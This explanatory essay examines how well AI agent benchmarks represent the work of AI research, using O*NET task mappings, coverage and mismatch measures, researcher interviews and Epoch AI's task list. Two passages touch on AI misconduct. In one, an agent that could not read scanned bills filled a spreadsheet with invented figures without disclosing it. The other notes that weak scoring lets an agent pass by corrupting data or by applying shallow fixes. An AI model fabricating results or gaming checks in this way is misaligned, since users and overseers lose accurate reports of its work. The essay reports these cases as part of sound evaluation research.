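# How well AI agent benchmarks represent the work of AI research

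## Splitting jobs into tasks and comparing tests with them

AI research, or AI R&D, is all the work of developing AI systems at a frontier company, from choosing research questions and writing training code to maintaining large computing clusters. Companies increasingly give parts of this work to agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. To learn how much of the work agents can do, developers and outside researchers test them on evaluation suites, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with scoring rules.

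Forecasters then use the scores to estimate when AI will automate AI research, which assumes that performance on the items in a suite indicates performance on a whole job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, criticizes the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Two popular trends to extrapolate are the growth of computing power and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent that can fine-tune a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

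The scores could still be a good guide if tested and untested work become automatable at about the same time. Checking this requires first listing the tasks that make up the job, as labour economists have been doing for other jobs for more than twenty years.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The task approach to labour markets treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which technology takes over before it takes over the whole job. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Benchmarks often fail to distinguish the two. A mathematics competition problem tests a skill that AI researchers use, whereas diagnosing a failed training run is a task they perform.

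The approach became standard after Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do routine tasks, which a machine can complete by following explicit programmed rules. Computers replaced people in these tasks and made people more productive in problem-solving and complex communication. They combined US job descriptions with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998, and found that routine work declined from the 1970s while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. Much of this change happened within occupations whose titles stayed the same. Their model explained 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and task changes within those occupations accounted for almost half of that effect.

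"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) gave driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as examples of what machines could not do. Its line between routine and nonroutine work is now out of date, but its method of asking task by task what machines can do has held up better.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model production as a set of tasks on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines perform every task up to a point I, and people perform the rest. In the simplest version, where each task has a fixed share of value, labour's share of value added is N − I. If automation moves I up by 0.1 and nothing else changes, labour's share falls by ten percentage points. New tasks for people raise N and push the share back up. To measure the effects on workers, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, compared 500 groups of US workers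 between 1980 and 2016. They found that a 10% loss of tasks to automation went with a 12% fall in relative wages and an 8.2% fall in hours worked per person.

Two cautions about this approach also apply to AI research. First, task lists go out of date because automation changes the remaining work and adds to it. For example, checking agents' output can become a job in itself. Second, a machine doesn't have to copy everything a worker does. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions even though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write summary memos if they can share information in other ways. A task missing from every benchmark is therefore a gap in the evidence, but not necessarily an obstacle to automation.

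### O\*NET and exposure studies

Task lists usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 19,000 task statements written for particular occupations. It also has more than 2,000 broader categories called detailed work activities, which recur across occupations and are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and 41 generalized ones. The file *Tasks to DWAs* links each task statement it contains to one or more detailed work activities, so a researcher can compare jobs even when their task statements share no wording.

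Workers and occupational analysts also rate the tasks. Importance runs from 1 to 5, relevance is the percentage of workers who consider the task part of their job, and frequency is how often they do it. According to O\*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, a task is core if at least 67% of workers find it relevant and its mean importance is at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental.

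The closest occupation to AI researcher is probably O\*NET's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which has 15 task statements and 18 detailed work activities. The tasks include analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", evaluating project plans, maintaining networks and adjusting operational budgets. None mentions an experiment or a machine-learning model. Autor had complained years earlier that O\*NET's measures were often vague and that occupation-level data hide differences between people with the same title. Both problems matter here. "Develop solutions", for example, could describe nearly any software benchmark. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone.

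Exposure studies, which are based on O\*NET, estimate how much of each occupation in the economy AI could speed up. In the most influential one, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the study's labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which sorted the task statements into classes in 2023. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose model is enough for the speed-up, ½ if the speed-up would need additional software or vision capabilities, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its task scores.

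Exposure measures do not show that workers have been displaced or predict that they will be. The number of workers counted as exposed also depends heavily on the conventions used. Mouchel and colleagues built a newer index with seven open-weight models, calibrated it to observed use of Anthropic's Claude, and found fewer exposed workers than the older labels gave. But they found more than the older labels gave when they did not credit speed-ups that needed further software. Data cannot determine how much credit such speed-ups should get.

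### Measuring the fit between a suite and a job

Exposure studies compare judgments of AI capabilities with a list of work tasks. A mapping replaces those judgments with actual test items and assigns each item to the work tasks or activities it exercises. Researchers have mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto O\*NET in this way.

Personnel psychologists faced the same problem with hiring tests. Content validity is the degree to which a test's items sample the content of the job. It matters most for work-sample tests, in which applicants perform pieces of the job itself. A typing test represents a copy typist's work well but an office manager's poorly, even if the manager types every day. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) applies validity theory to agents, following the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score.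 A benchmark suite can therefore support the claim that an agent fixes software bugs without supporting the claim that it does a software engineer's job.

Four measures help make the comparison precise. Suppose a job has k categories of task. Let wᵢ be category i's share of the work and tᵢ its share of the test items, with each set of shares adding up to 100%.

- **Coverage** is the share of categories that at least one item touches: (number of categories with tᵢ > 0) ÷ k.
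- **Weighted coverage** counts each category by its share of the work: Σ wᵢ over the categories with tᵢ > 0.
- **Mismatch** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares: ½ Σ |tᵢ − wᵢ|. It is 0% when the items follow the work exactly and 100% when they do not overlap with it at all.
- **Representativeness** is how far the items match real tasks in scope, context, difficulty and standard of success, as well as in topic. It has no single agreed formula, but an evaluator can report a share for each of these dimensions: (items that match real tasks on the dimension) ÷ (all items).

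The following example is invented. It divides research into six stages and compares the time researchers spend on each with the contents of a benchmark suite.

| Stage of research | Share of working time | Share of test items | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Designing experiments | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Writing code | 35% | 75% | 40 |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 15% | 5% | 10 |
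| Analysing results | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Deciding what to scale up or stop | 10% | 0% | 10 |

Four of the six stages have at least one item, so coverage is 67%. Those four stages take up 15 + 35 + 15 + 15 = 80% of working time, which is the weighted coverage. The differences add up to 80 points, and the mismatch is half of that, or 40%. The suite's makers would have to move 40% of its items to other stages to match the working week.

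The 80% figure measures coverage, not the share of the job that an agent can do, and a single item is enough to cover a stage. An agent that passed every coding item and failed everything else would have an average score of 75%, although coding takes only 35% of the time.

Coverage is also easy to inflate by using broader categories. If the six stages are merged into three pairs (choosing questions with designing experiments, writing code with running experiments, and analysing results with deciding what to do next), coverage and weighted coverage both rise to 100% and the mismatch falls to 30%, even though the suite hasn't changed. Figures from two mappings are comparable only if their task lists are about equally detailed.

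A suite with no mismatch may still misrepresent the work, because these sums count an item as a match if its topic fits. Hua and colleagues ask benchmark designers to report four things: which activity a test represents, in what setting, what the work must produce for the next person, and which part of that product is scored. They applied this to APEX-SWE, a suite of software engineering tasks. One item requires the agent to upload a file of user records to cloud storage. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts, which uploaded made-up users, only the first row, or scrambled email addresses. All three passed all six tests. In 13 of the suite's 25 public tasks of this type, the researchers found that an agent could corrupt data from the source and still get full marks, yet a mapping by topic would record all 13 as covered.

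### Choosing the weights

Weighted coverage and mismatch both depend on what wᵢ measures, and economists who study exposure have used at least half a dozen different weights. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. If core tasks count fully and supplemental tasks count half, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to AI, but those tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take only about 16% of their working hours. Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed.

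However, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9995 between occupation scores calculated with and without weighting tasks by importance. The two findings are compatible because importance ratings span only 1 to 5, so weighting by them barely changes an average, while working time varies enormously between tasks. The high correlation is therefore a reason to distrust importance as a substitute for time, but not a reason to ignore time.

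Good data on time are scarce, however. O\*NET records how often workers perform a task but not how long it takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) assume that every occurrence within an occupation lasts equally long, and acknowledge that this may underweight rare but lengthy "deep work". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead have a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then solve for durations that add up to a working day. The assumption of equal length looks especially weak for research, because it gives answering a message the same duration as designing an experiment.

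Weighting tasks by pay instead of hours is also defensible, and it gives more weight to the work of expensive staff. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the tasks AI-equipped software could speed up make up 42% of US labour input but about 51% of the wage bill. AI research tasks could also be weighted by compute spending or by their effect on progress. The imaginary suite gives quite different results under each weighting. All the weights below are again invented, and the stages are in the same order as before.

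| Weight | Shares of the six stages | Weighted coverage | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 10, 15, 35, 15, 15, 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Compute spending | 0, 5, 10, 80, 5, 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Effect on progress | 30, 20, 10, 10, 15, 15% | 55% | 65% |

Weighting by compute gives perfect coverage but the worst mismatch of the three, because most compute spending goes on running experiments and only one item in twenty tests that stage. Weighting by effect on progress, meaning how much research output would suffer if a stage were done less well, highlights the two stages that the suite doesn't test. Forecasters probably care most about effect on progress, but it is by far the hardest to measure, because timesheets don't show that an hour spent choosing the right question may be worth weeks of coding.

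The time people spend working on each stage of research is the practical starting point, because formulas for research speed use each stage's share of that time as an input. These shares need a date because they change as agents take over work. Once agents write most of the code, people spend fewer hours on coding, so a suite of coding tests will appear to match the human working week less well, even though neither the suite nor the code that research requires has changed.

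## Mapping 43 agent benchmarks onto the US occupational database

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 test items in all, onto O\*NET and compared the result with US employment and pay. They found that benchmark designers concentrate on programming, while most people in the US do other work. The details of the mapping give several reasons to doubt that the benchmarks are a good guide to AI research, even though AI researchers do much of their work in code.

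### How the mapping works

Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if agents had to act in an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop, and if at least some of its items corresponded to real work. They then built two classification trees from O\*NET.

The first tree sorts work by domain. It starts from O\*NET's 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and branches into 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve a computer. The second tree sorts work by what people do, whatever their occupation. Its four main branches (information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others) lead to O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities. The researchers call these activities "skills", but they are things people do, such as getting information, rather than capabilities in Autor's sense.

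To save money, the researchers labelled only a sample. They drew items from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 items. The coverage figures stayed stable when they shuffled each benchmark's sample 500 times and reran the stopping rule. But sampling changed the mix of items. Three very large benchmarks, WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench, hold 68% of the original items but only 14% of the sample, because few benchmarks contribute more than 300 items to it. The study's percentages are therefore closer to an average across benchmarks than to figures for the whole pool of items.

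OpenAI's GPT-5 read each sampled item's instructions together with the domain and activity trees and listed every branch that applied. For example, an item in which the agent reviews how a company has categorized its expenses falls under both financial operations and office support. GPT-5 found a valid place for 91.2% of items in the domain tree and 95.5% in the activity tree.

According to the main text, two annotators then checked the labels on 90 items, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for activities. The appendix instead describes three graduate students who checked 20 items from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Agreement is around 90% in both accounts, but they can't describe the same check. The students also graded labels that the model had already proposed, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.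 Many disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or to computing.

### Where the items fall

Together the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 domains, or job families (56.5%), and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). Coverage of activities is higher partly because one benchmark item often involves several activities, even when it belongs to a narrow field.

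The items are spread very unevenly across domains. The largest domain is computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment according to Wang and colleagues. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports 8,622 items in this domain, citing the study's chart. That is 45% of the 19,179 domain labels in the sample (an item can have more than one).

Management is at the other extreme, with only 1.4% of the labels even though a language model classified 88% of managers' tasks as digital. That share is uncertain because another summary of the study, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, gives a count of 676, which would be 3.5%. Either share is small for a domain that employs about 11 million people. Legal work is 70% digital and received 0.3% of the labels, while architecture and engineering are 71% digital and received 0.7%.

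"Getting information" and "working with computers" dominate the other tree. The second alone has 6,840 items, according to The Decoder. Interaction with others is barely represented. Few items involve communicating with supervisors, and none involve guiding subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, since benchmark designers prefer work they can specify in a short instruction and check automatically.

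### AI research on the two maps

Four of the 43 benchmarks are especially relevant to AI research. MLE-Bench and MLGym test machine-learning work, CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results, and SWE-bench tests whether they can fix problems in software. GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, has the highest coverage of any single benchmark and is included for comparison. The category counts below were calculated from the study's percentages.

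| Benchmark | Items | Items sampled | Domains covered | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | 82 | 82 | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 8 of 41 (19.5%) |
| MLGym | 19 | 19 | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 45 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 300 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| GDPval | 220 | 220 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 10,288 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |

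AI research looks well tested on the domain map partly because it falls under computing and mathematics, a very broad label. The chart puts 8,622 items under computing, but the software and science benchmarks supplied only 3,777 of the sampled items. If the chart counts each item once per domain, as the study's formula does, more than half of the computing items must come from benchmarks for web browsing, office work and other purposes. The machine learning benchmarks MLE-Bench and MLGym together supplied 101 items, about 1% of the sample.

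The number of domains a benchmark covers is also a poor measure of how varied its research work is. MLE-Bench covers eight, probably because its datasets come from many fields. An agent that trains one model on medical images and another on sales records works in two domains but does much the same research task in both.

The activity map is more revealing. Together, the four benchmarks cover between 8 and 24 of the 41 activities, depending on how much they overlap. The near-absence of interaction with others matters for AI research too, because researchers at a frontier company divide work among colleagues, negotiate for computing time and explain results to the people who decide what to fund.

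Decisions are harder to assess because O\*NET groups them under a single activity, "making decisions and solving problems", and an item can count towards it whether the agent chooses a learning rate or a year's research agenda. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) mapped 452 public benchmarks onto the same 41 activities and found that this one was among the most heavily covered. The activity map can therefore make research decisions look well tested even when the items contain only small technical choices.

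Several important AI research suites are also missing from the table, including RE-Bench (a set of research engineering problems), PaperBench (which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers), and HCAST (which researchers use to estimate time horizons). The study therefore can't show whether the suites closest to frontier research fill the gaps it found elsewhere.

Even within programming, a benchmark can have many items and still not have the right mix of tasks. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used coding agents. The engineers asked questions about their code, planned changes, requested reviews and reorganized existing programs, often doing several of these in one session. Benchmarks built from reported software issues have a much narrower mix. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for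 Practice* (2026) compares 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. Although all the tasks involve resolving issues or adding features, it finds differences between every pair of benchmarks. These findings suggest that "programming" is too broad a category for the work of software teams, and therefore also for AI research.

### Relevance and representativeness

Wang and colleagues recognize that a match on either tree shows only that an item is relevant to a kind of work, not that it is representative of that work.

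They use the number of categories per item as a rough indicator. Although 77.1% of items belong to more than one domain, only 8.5% belong to more than three. In the activity tree, 27.0% of items require a single activity and 32.6% require four or more. Tasks written by people, such as those in GDPval, tend to combine more activities than automatically generated ones.

ColBench shows that a benchmark can be relevant to many kinds of work without being representative of them, because it can reach high coverage by including many simple tasks from different categories. ColBench covers 10 domains and 20 activities, more than any other software benchmark in the study, but the researchers single it out as an example of automatically generated tasks that capture only simplified fragments of real work.

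The indicator has its own weakness because it measures breadth but not depth. A researcher might spend two weeks finding out why a training run became unstable, and all of that work could fall under one or two activities. It would then count as simpler than an office task that involves reading a message, updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague.

### Counting steps instead of hours

Wang and colleagues compare difficulty across benchmarks by counting the steps in a task, a method from Wang, Shao and colleagues' *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). Software splits a recording of someone's computer use wherever the screen changes sharply. A language model then merges neighbouring segments that serve the same goal, names each goal, and groups the goals into larger ones. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains.

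Autonomy is then the highest complexity at which an agent still succeeds often enough, or the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H, where SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the required rate. Suppose an agent completes 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of five-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks. If H is 80%, its autonomy among these three levels is five. In the study's example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm with 80% reliability. The agents' past results fall short at that complexity, so the study's system recommends splitting off smaller pieces. In most domains the recorded tasks had no more than six steps, and even in software, success fell sharply as the number of steps increased.

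The researchers prefer steps to human completion time, which time-horizon studies use, because time depends on the person's expertise as well as the task's difficulty. They also reject counting an agent's raw actions, because one agent may type a whole file in a single action while another needs dozens.

The 2025 study gives some support to treating steps as a stable unit. Wang and colleagues recruited 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. People who worked without AI matched one another on 84.0% of steps. But people who used AI to automate a whole task matched unaided workers on 40.3% of steps, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging instead of building. The number of steps therefore depends on the tools available as well as on the task.

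Step counts can also give odd results. Among the published examples, writing functions to load and prepare datasets is at level 4, while searching a README file for instructions on fine-tuning a model is at level 8. In the main validation, a language model compared tasks at adjacent levels and rated those at the higher level as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. The measure also leaves out how strongly steps depend on one another and how much conditions change during a task, which the researchers say they couldn't estimate reliably from task descriptions. Both are central to research, where an early result can make the rest of a plan pointless.

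Human time is a flawed measure of a task's size, but it reflects how long an investigation takes, and forecasters can convert it into cost and calendar time. For AI research, step counts are probably more useful for locating failures within a task than for replacing human time as a measure of its size.

Agents can also follow the same steps as people and produce worse work. In the 2025 comparison, agents and people shared 83.0% of steps, almost always in the same order, and agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented figures without disclosing it. Those agents ran on 2025 models, so the success rates are out of date, but the problem for a mapping remains, because the step "extract the data" appears in the record whether or not the data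 are real.

### What a score can support

Hua and colleagues address this problem by separating the work that a benchmark represents from the part that it scores. O\*NET's detailed and intermediate activities are too fine-grained to use as consistent labels, so they first grouped thousands of O\*NET task statements by meaning into 108 clusters, then reviewed and merged these into 18 work activities. The largest are analysis and administration, and others include design, troubleshooting, coordination, investigation and record-keeping.

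The vocabulary fits parts of AI research well. Diagnosing a failed training run is troubleshooting, planning an experiment is design, and allocating computing time is administration or coordination. The labels are deliberately broad, so two tasks with the same label may call for very different outputs. For example, an analysis can produce a single number or a memo that colleagues can check.

The researchers then examine what a good score shows. OfficeQA Pro, for instance, tests agents with questions about a collection of US Treasury bulletins and marks only the final number. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the agent found the right tables, although the benchmark's makers say it tests reasoning from the documents. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because the scoring omits something that the task or the makers' claims require.

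GDPval has a different limitation, which is its scope. In one task, the agent designs a tool for assessing the risks of federal grant applicants, and experts compare the result with a professional's version. This comparison supports a claim about the quality of that document, but not about whether the agent could handle approvals and records in a grants office, which the task wasn't designed to test. The test doesn't need to be rewritten for this reason, but claims based on it should be narrower.

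The same distinction applies to AI research. A benchmark item might require an agent to explain why a training run failed and fix it, but check only that the new run finishes. An agent could then get full marks by lowering the learning rate without understanding the fault, so the unchecked explanation is an evaluation gap. The decision about whether the run was worth repeating is outside the item's scope, so the score provides no evidence about it.

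The audit of APEX-SWE's tests suggests that such gaps are most likely when a task requires a collection of records. This was true of 11 of the 13 tasks in which wrong data could pass, whereas 10 of the 12 tasks with complete checks required a single record or value. Research results usually resemble collections, such as a table of scores from many runs, and are therefore harder to check in full.

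### How far to trust the numbers

A simple tally would count an occupation as covered even if a benchmark tested only a small part of the job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of each occupation's relevant intermediate activities its items test. Its 114 items for economists test only 2 of 10 activities, and its items for market research analysts test 1 of 11.

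A coverage figure such as 85.4% depends partly on which benchmarks the researchers chose and how they labelled them. Hudson used more than ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues, including many that don't test agents, but found none that covered physical or managerial activities. He assigned each benchmark as a whole, according to what it mainly measures, whereas Wang and colleagues labelled individual items and counted every activity that applied.

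Labelling errors affect small categories most. If 10% of the sampled items are mislabelled, that is about 1,000 errors, while a category with 1.4% of domain labels has only about 270 labels. That many errors would not change the finding that computing dominates, but they could noticeably shift the figure for management or law.

The table of benchmarks also dates from early 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to one of the 43, requires more than 250 steps per task in its strongest evaluation setting, compared with roughly 30 in the original. A category that had only short tasks in early 2026 may now have much longer ones, but its coverage figure would be the same.

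The employment weights are the least suitable part of the method for AI research. The method weights activities by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's importance ratings, which vary little. "Getting information" and "working with computers" get 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, but an even split among 41 activities would give each 2.4%. These figures therefore don't show that people spend little of their day on a computer. The 7.6% for computing and mathematics is also puzzling, because the chart puts 5.2 million people in that domain. That would be 7.6% of only about 68 million workers, well under half of US employment. The percentage may count only computer-based work.

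Whatever the correct percentage, national employment is a poor guide to what an AI research suite should contain. The closest occupation in O*NET, computer and information research scientists, had 40,300 US jobs in 2024, less than 1% of the domain's 5.2 million. Many of these scientists don't work on AI, and some AI researchers have other job titles. Measured against employment shares, a suite that matched AI research perfectly would look like an extreme case of over-testing.

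## Lists of the tasks that make up AI research

Evaluators need a list of the tasks in AI research to compare benchmarks with that field instead of with the whole US economy. The closest entry in O*NET, for computer and information research scientists, helps little. By a rough count, nine of its 15 task statements are about consulting people or managing people, plans and budgets. The entry mentions the machine-learning tools TensorFlow and PyTorch, but only in a long list of software that also includes Microsoft PowerPoint and Google Ads.

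The task statements are also too broad for tracking automation. Debugging and choosing which training methods to try both count as analysing problems to develop solutions, so a rater would have to give them a single score. If agents took over debugging while people kept choosing the methods, nobody could tell from that score which part of the work had changed.

O\*NET's lists also leave out some tasks. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers to build detailed task lists for six occupations. The researchers found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, about 13 per occupation. Asking people what they do is therefore a sensible way to start a new list, and Epoch AI had already tried it with AI researchers.

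### Eight interviews about research work

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Only four had experience developing large language models at a frontier company or for a leading open-source project.

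The participants' descriptions of their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Owen divided the first four into eight tasks and summarized how easily the participants thought AI could automate each.

| Area | Task | Example | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
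| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Turning an idea into an experiment plan | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Trying a change to a model's architecture | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making a system use less memory | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training | Allocating computing power | Unclear |
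| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for problems | Easier |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Judging whether results confirm a hypothesis | Harder |

These tasks don't happen in a fixed order. A researcher building a prototype may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about the cause and run a smaller experiment to test it. One bug can therefore involve all four areas, and whoever records the researcher's time has to decide whether the whole episode counts as debugging.

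The tasks also vary with the scale of the experiments. Only two participants described running experiments as a distinct set of tasks, and one of them kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them. Running experiments is probably a larger part of the work at a frontier company than these eight interviews suggest.

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that these tasks take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. A benchmark suite that divided its tasks the way participants divide their time would therefore consist mostly of engineering, and would include few tasks that test the decisions that determine whether a project is worth doing.

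All eight also expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to run experiments from plain-language descriptions by then. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists' forecast has held up better so far. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. However, this figure doesn't measure the share of researchers' time, which is what Owen asked about.

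### Would passing two tests automate half the work?

Owen showed the participants two agent tests then in development. In the first, an agent modifies a language model's attention mechanism, which relates each word in a text to the others, to compute only some of those relations. The agent then trains the modified model further and measures its performance. In the second, an agent must fix code for Nvidia chips where operations running in parallel interfere with one another.

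Six of the eight predicted that agents that could do one or both of these kinds of work would have a substantial effect on their own. One said that an agent that could implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took up about 70% of coding time. Owen concludes from this that these agents might automate half of researchers' current hours.

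That estimate covers whole kinds of work, but each test is only one example of its kind. An agent might pass the attention test because its training data included a very similar exercise, then fail on an unfamiliar codebase. Four participants asked for variations on the tests, and two wanted evaluators to examine reliability in depth. Having to check everything an unreliable agent produces can take a researcher as much time as the agent saves.

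Two participants doubted that passing the tests would matter much, because research depends on harder, more open-ended work. One of them thought the attention task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and said the most useful debugging would deal with code that runs without an error message but gives mathematically wrong results. According to Owen's shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), both predicted that an AI system that could pass these tests but do nothing harder would have little value for automating research. Owen notes that they may have expected much the same progress in AI capabilities as the other participants but considered those capabilities less useful.

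One sceptic also argued that researchers learn from writing the code themselves, because it makes them notice each decision, which they need to remember when something goes wrong later. An agent that takes over the coding could save hours on implementation but make the analysis harder. An estimate based on hours leaves out this effect because it treats the tasks as separable.

Owen acknowledges that all these estimates are approximate and speculative, and recommends measuring how researchers spend their time, for example with screen recordings. The interviews are better evidence of what the tasks are than of how much time each one takes.

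### Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a much more detailed list in Epoch AI's newsletter. They based it on a literature review and brainstorming, and described it as a first attempt. Epoch AI notes on the newsletter version that the post gives its authors' views and not necessarily the organization's.

The list has six stages: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each stage has inputs and outputs. Run, for example, could take a benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of final results. The stages divide into subcategories, which contain more than sixty tasks with descriptions and examples.

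The Run category has three subcategories. Hardware infrastructure operations keep large clusters healthy and well used. Inference reliability engineering keeps finished models running for their users. Monitoring runs involves watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the runs back to normal.

These activities can call for very different abilities. If the measured error in a large training run suddenly starts to rise, an automatic alarm may be enough to detect it. Finding the cause means deciding between possibilities such as a faulty chip, a bad batch of data, or a learning rate that is too high. Someone must then choose whether to restart from a saved copy, skip some data, or let the run continue and hope it recovers. A wrong choice can waste a lot of computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes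 monitoring large runs as particularly tricky because it relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

The authors dealt with this kind of difference by splitting any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times. They also made finer distinctions among tasks that require research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

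They considered organizing the list by phase of model development instead: pre-training on large amounts of data, post-training to refine the model, and inference, when people use it. But writing experiment code would then appear under several phases, and some tasks would not fit under any.

The splitting rule makes each rating easier to interpret, but it affects the totals. In a hypothetical list of ten tasks, AI has automated six engineering tasks but not the other four, which are judgment tasks, so the automated share is 60%. If the list's makers split two of the judgment tasks into three parts each, the list grows to 14 tasks and the automated share falls to 43%, although AI does as much work as before. Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks automated over time, which would require a fixed list or a weighting in which the parts of a split task together keep the original task's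 weight.

### The automation scale

The authors rated every task from 0 to 5 according to how far they thought current AI systems automated it.

| Level | AI's role | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | All the work |
| 1 | Marginal, such as looking things up or polishing text | The same work as before |
| 2 | Assists, with meaningful gains on parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
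| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | Make decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The step from 3 to 4 is especially important because the person stops directing the work and starts supervising it. The levels are ranks, so the steps between them need not be equal. A company's average rating of 3 could mean that people and AI collaborate on every task, or that AI does half the tasks alone and barely helps with the rest. A forecaster would expect very different things in these two cases, so the number of tasks at each level is more informative than the average.

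The scale also combines how much work AI does with how much people check it. If an agent writes a whole program from a short request and an engineer then reads every line, the agent's contribution fits level 4 but the engineer's review fits level 2.

The ratings also depend on what agents are permitted to do. An agent may be able to judge whether a costly training run should go ahead, but the company may reserve that decision for its chief scientist. The task would then get a low rating because of company policy, and the rating could rise sharply as soon as the policy changed. Pistillo and colleagues allow for this by counting the transfer of AI research to agents as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do all of it. They also divide the work differently, into execution, review of agents' work, and decision-making, which includes setting research directions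 and authorizing steps that are hard to reverse, such as deploying a model.

### Where the lists disagree

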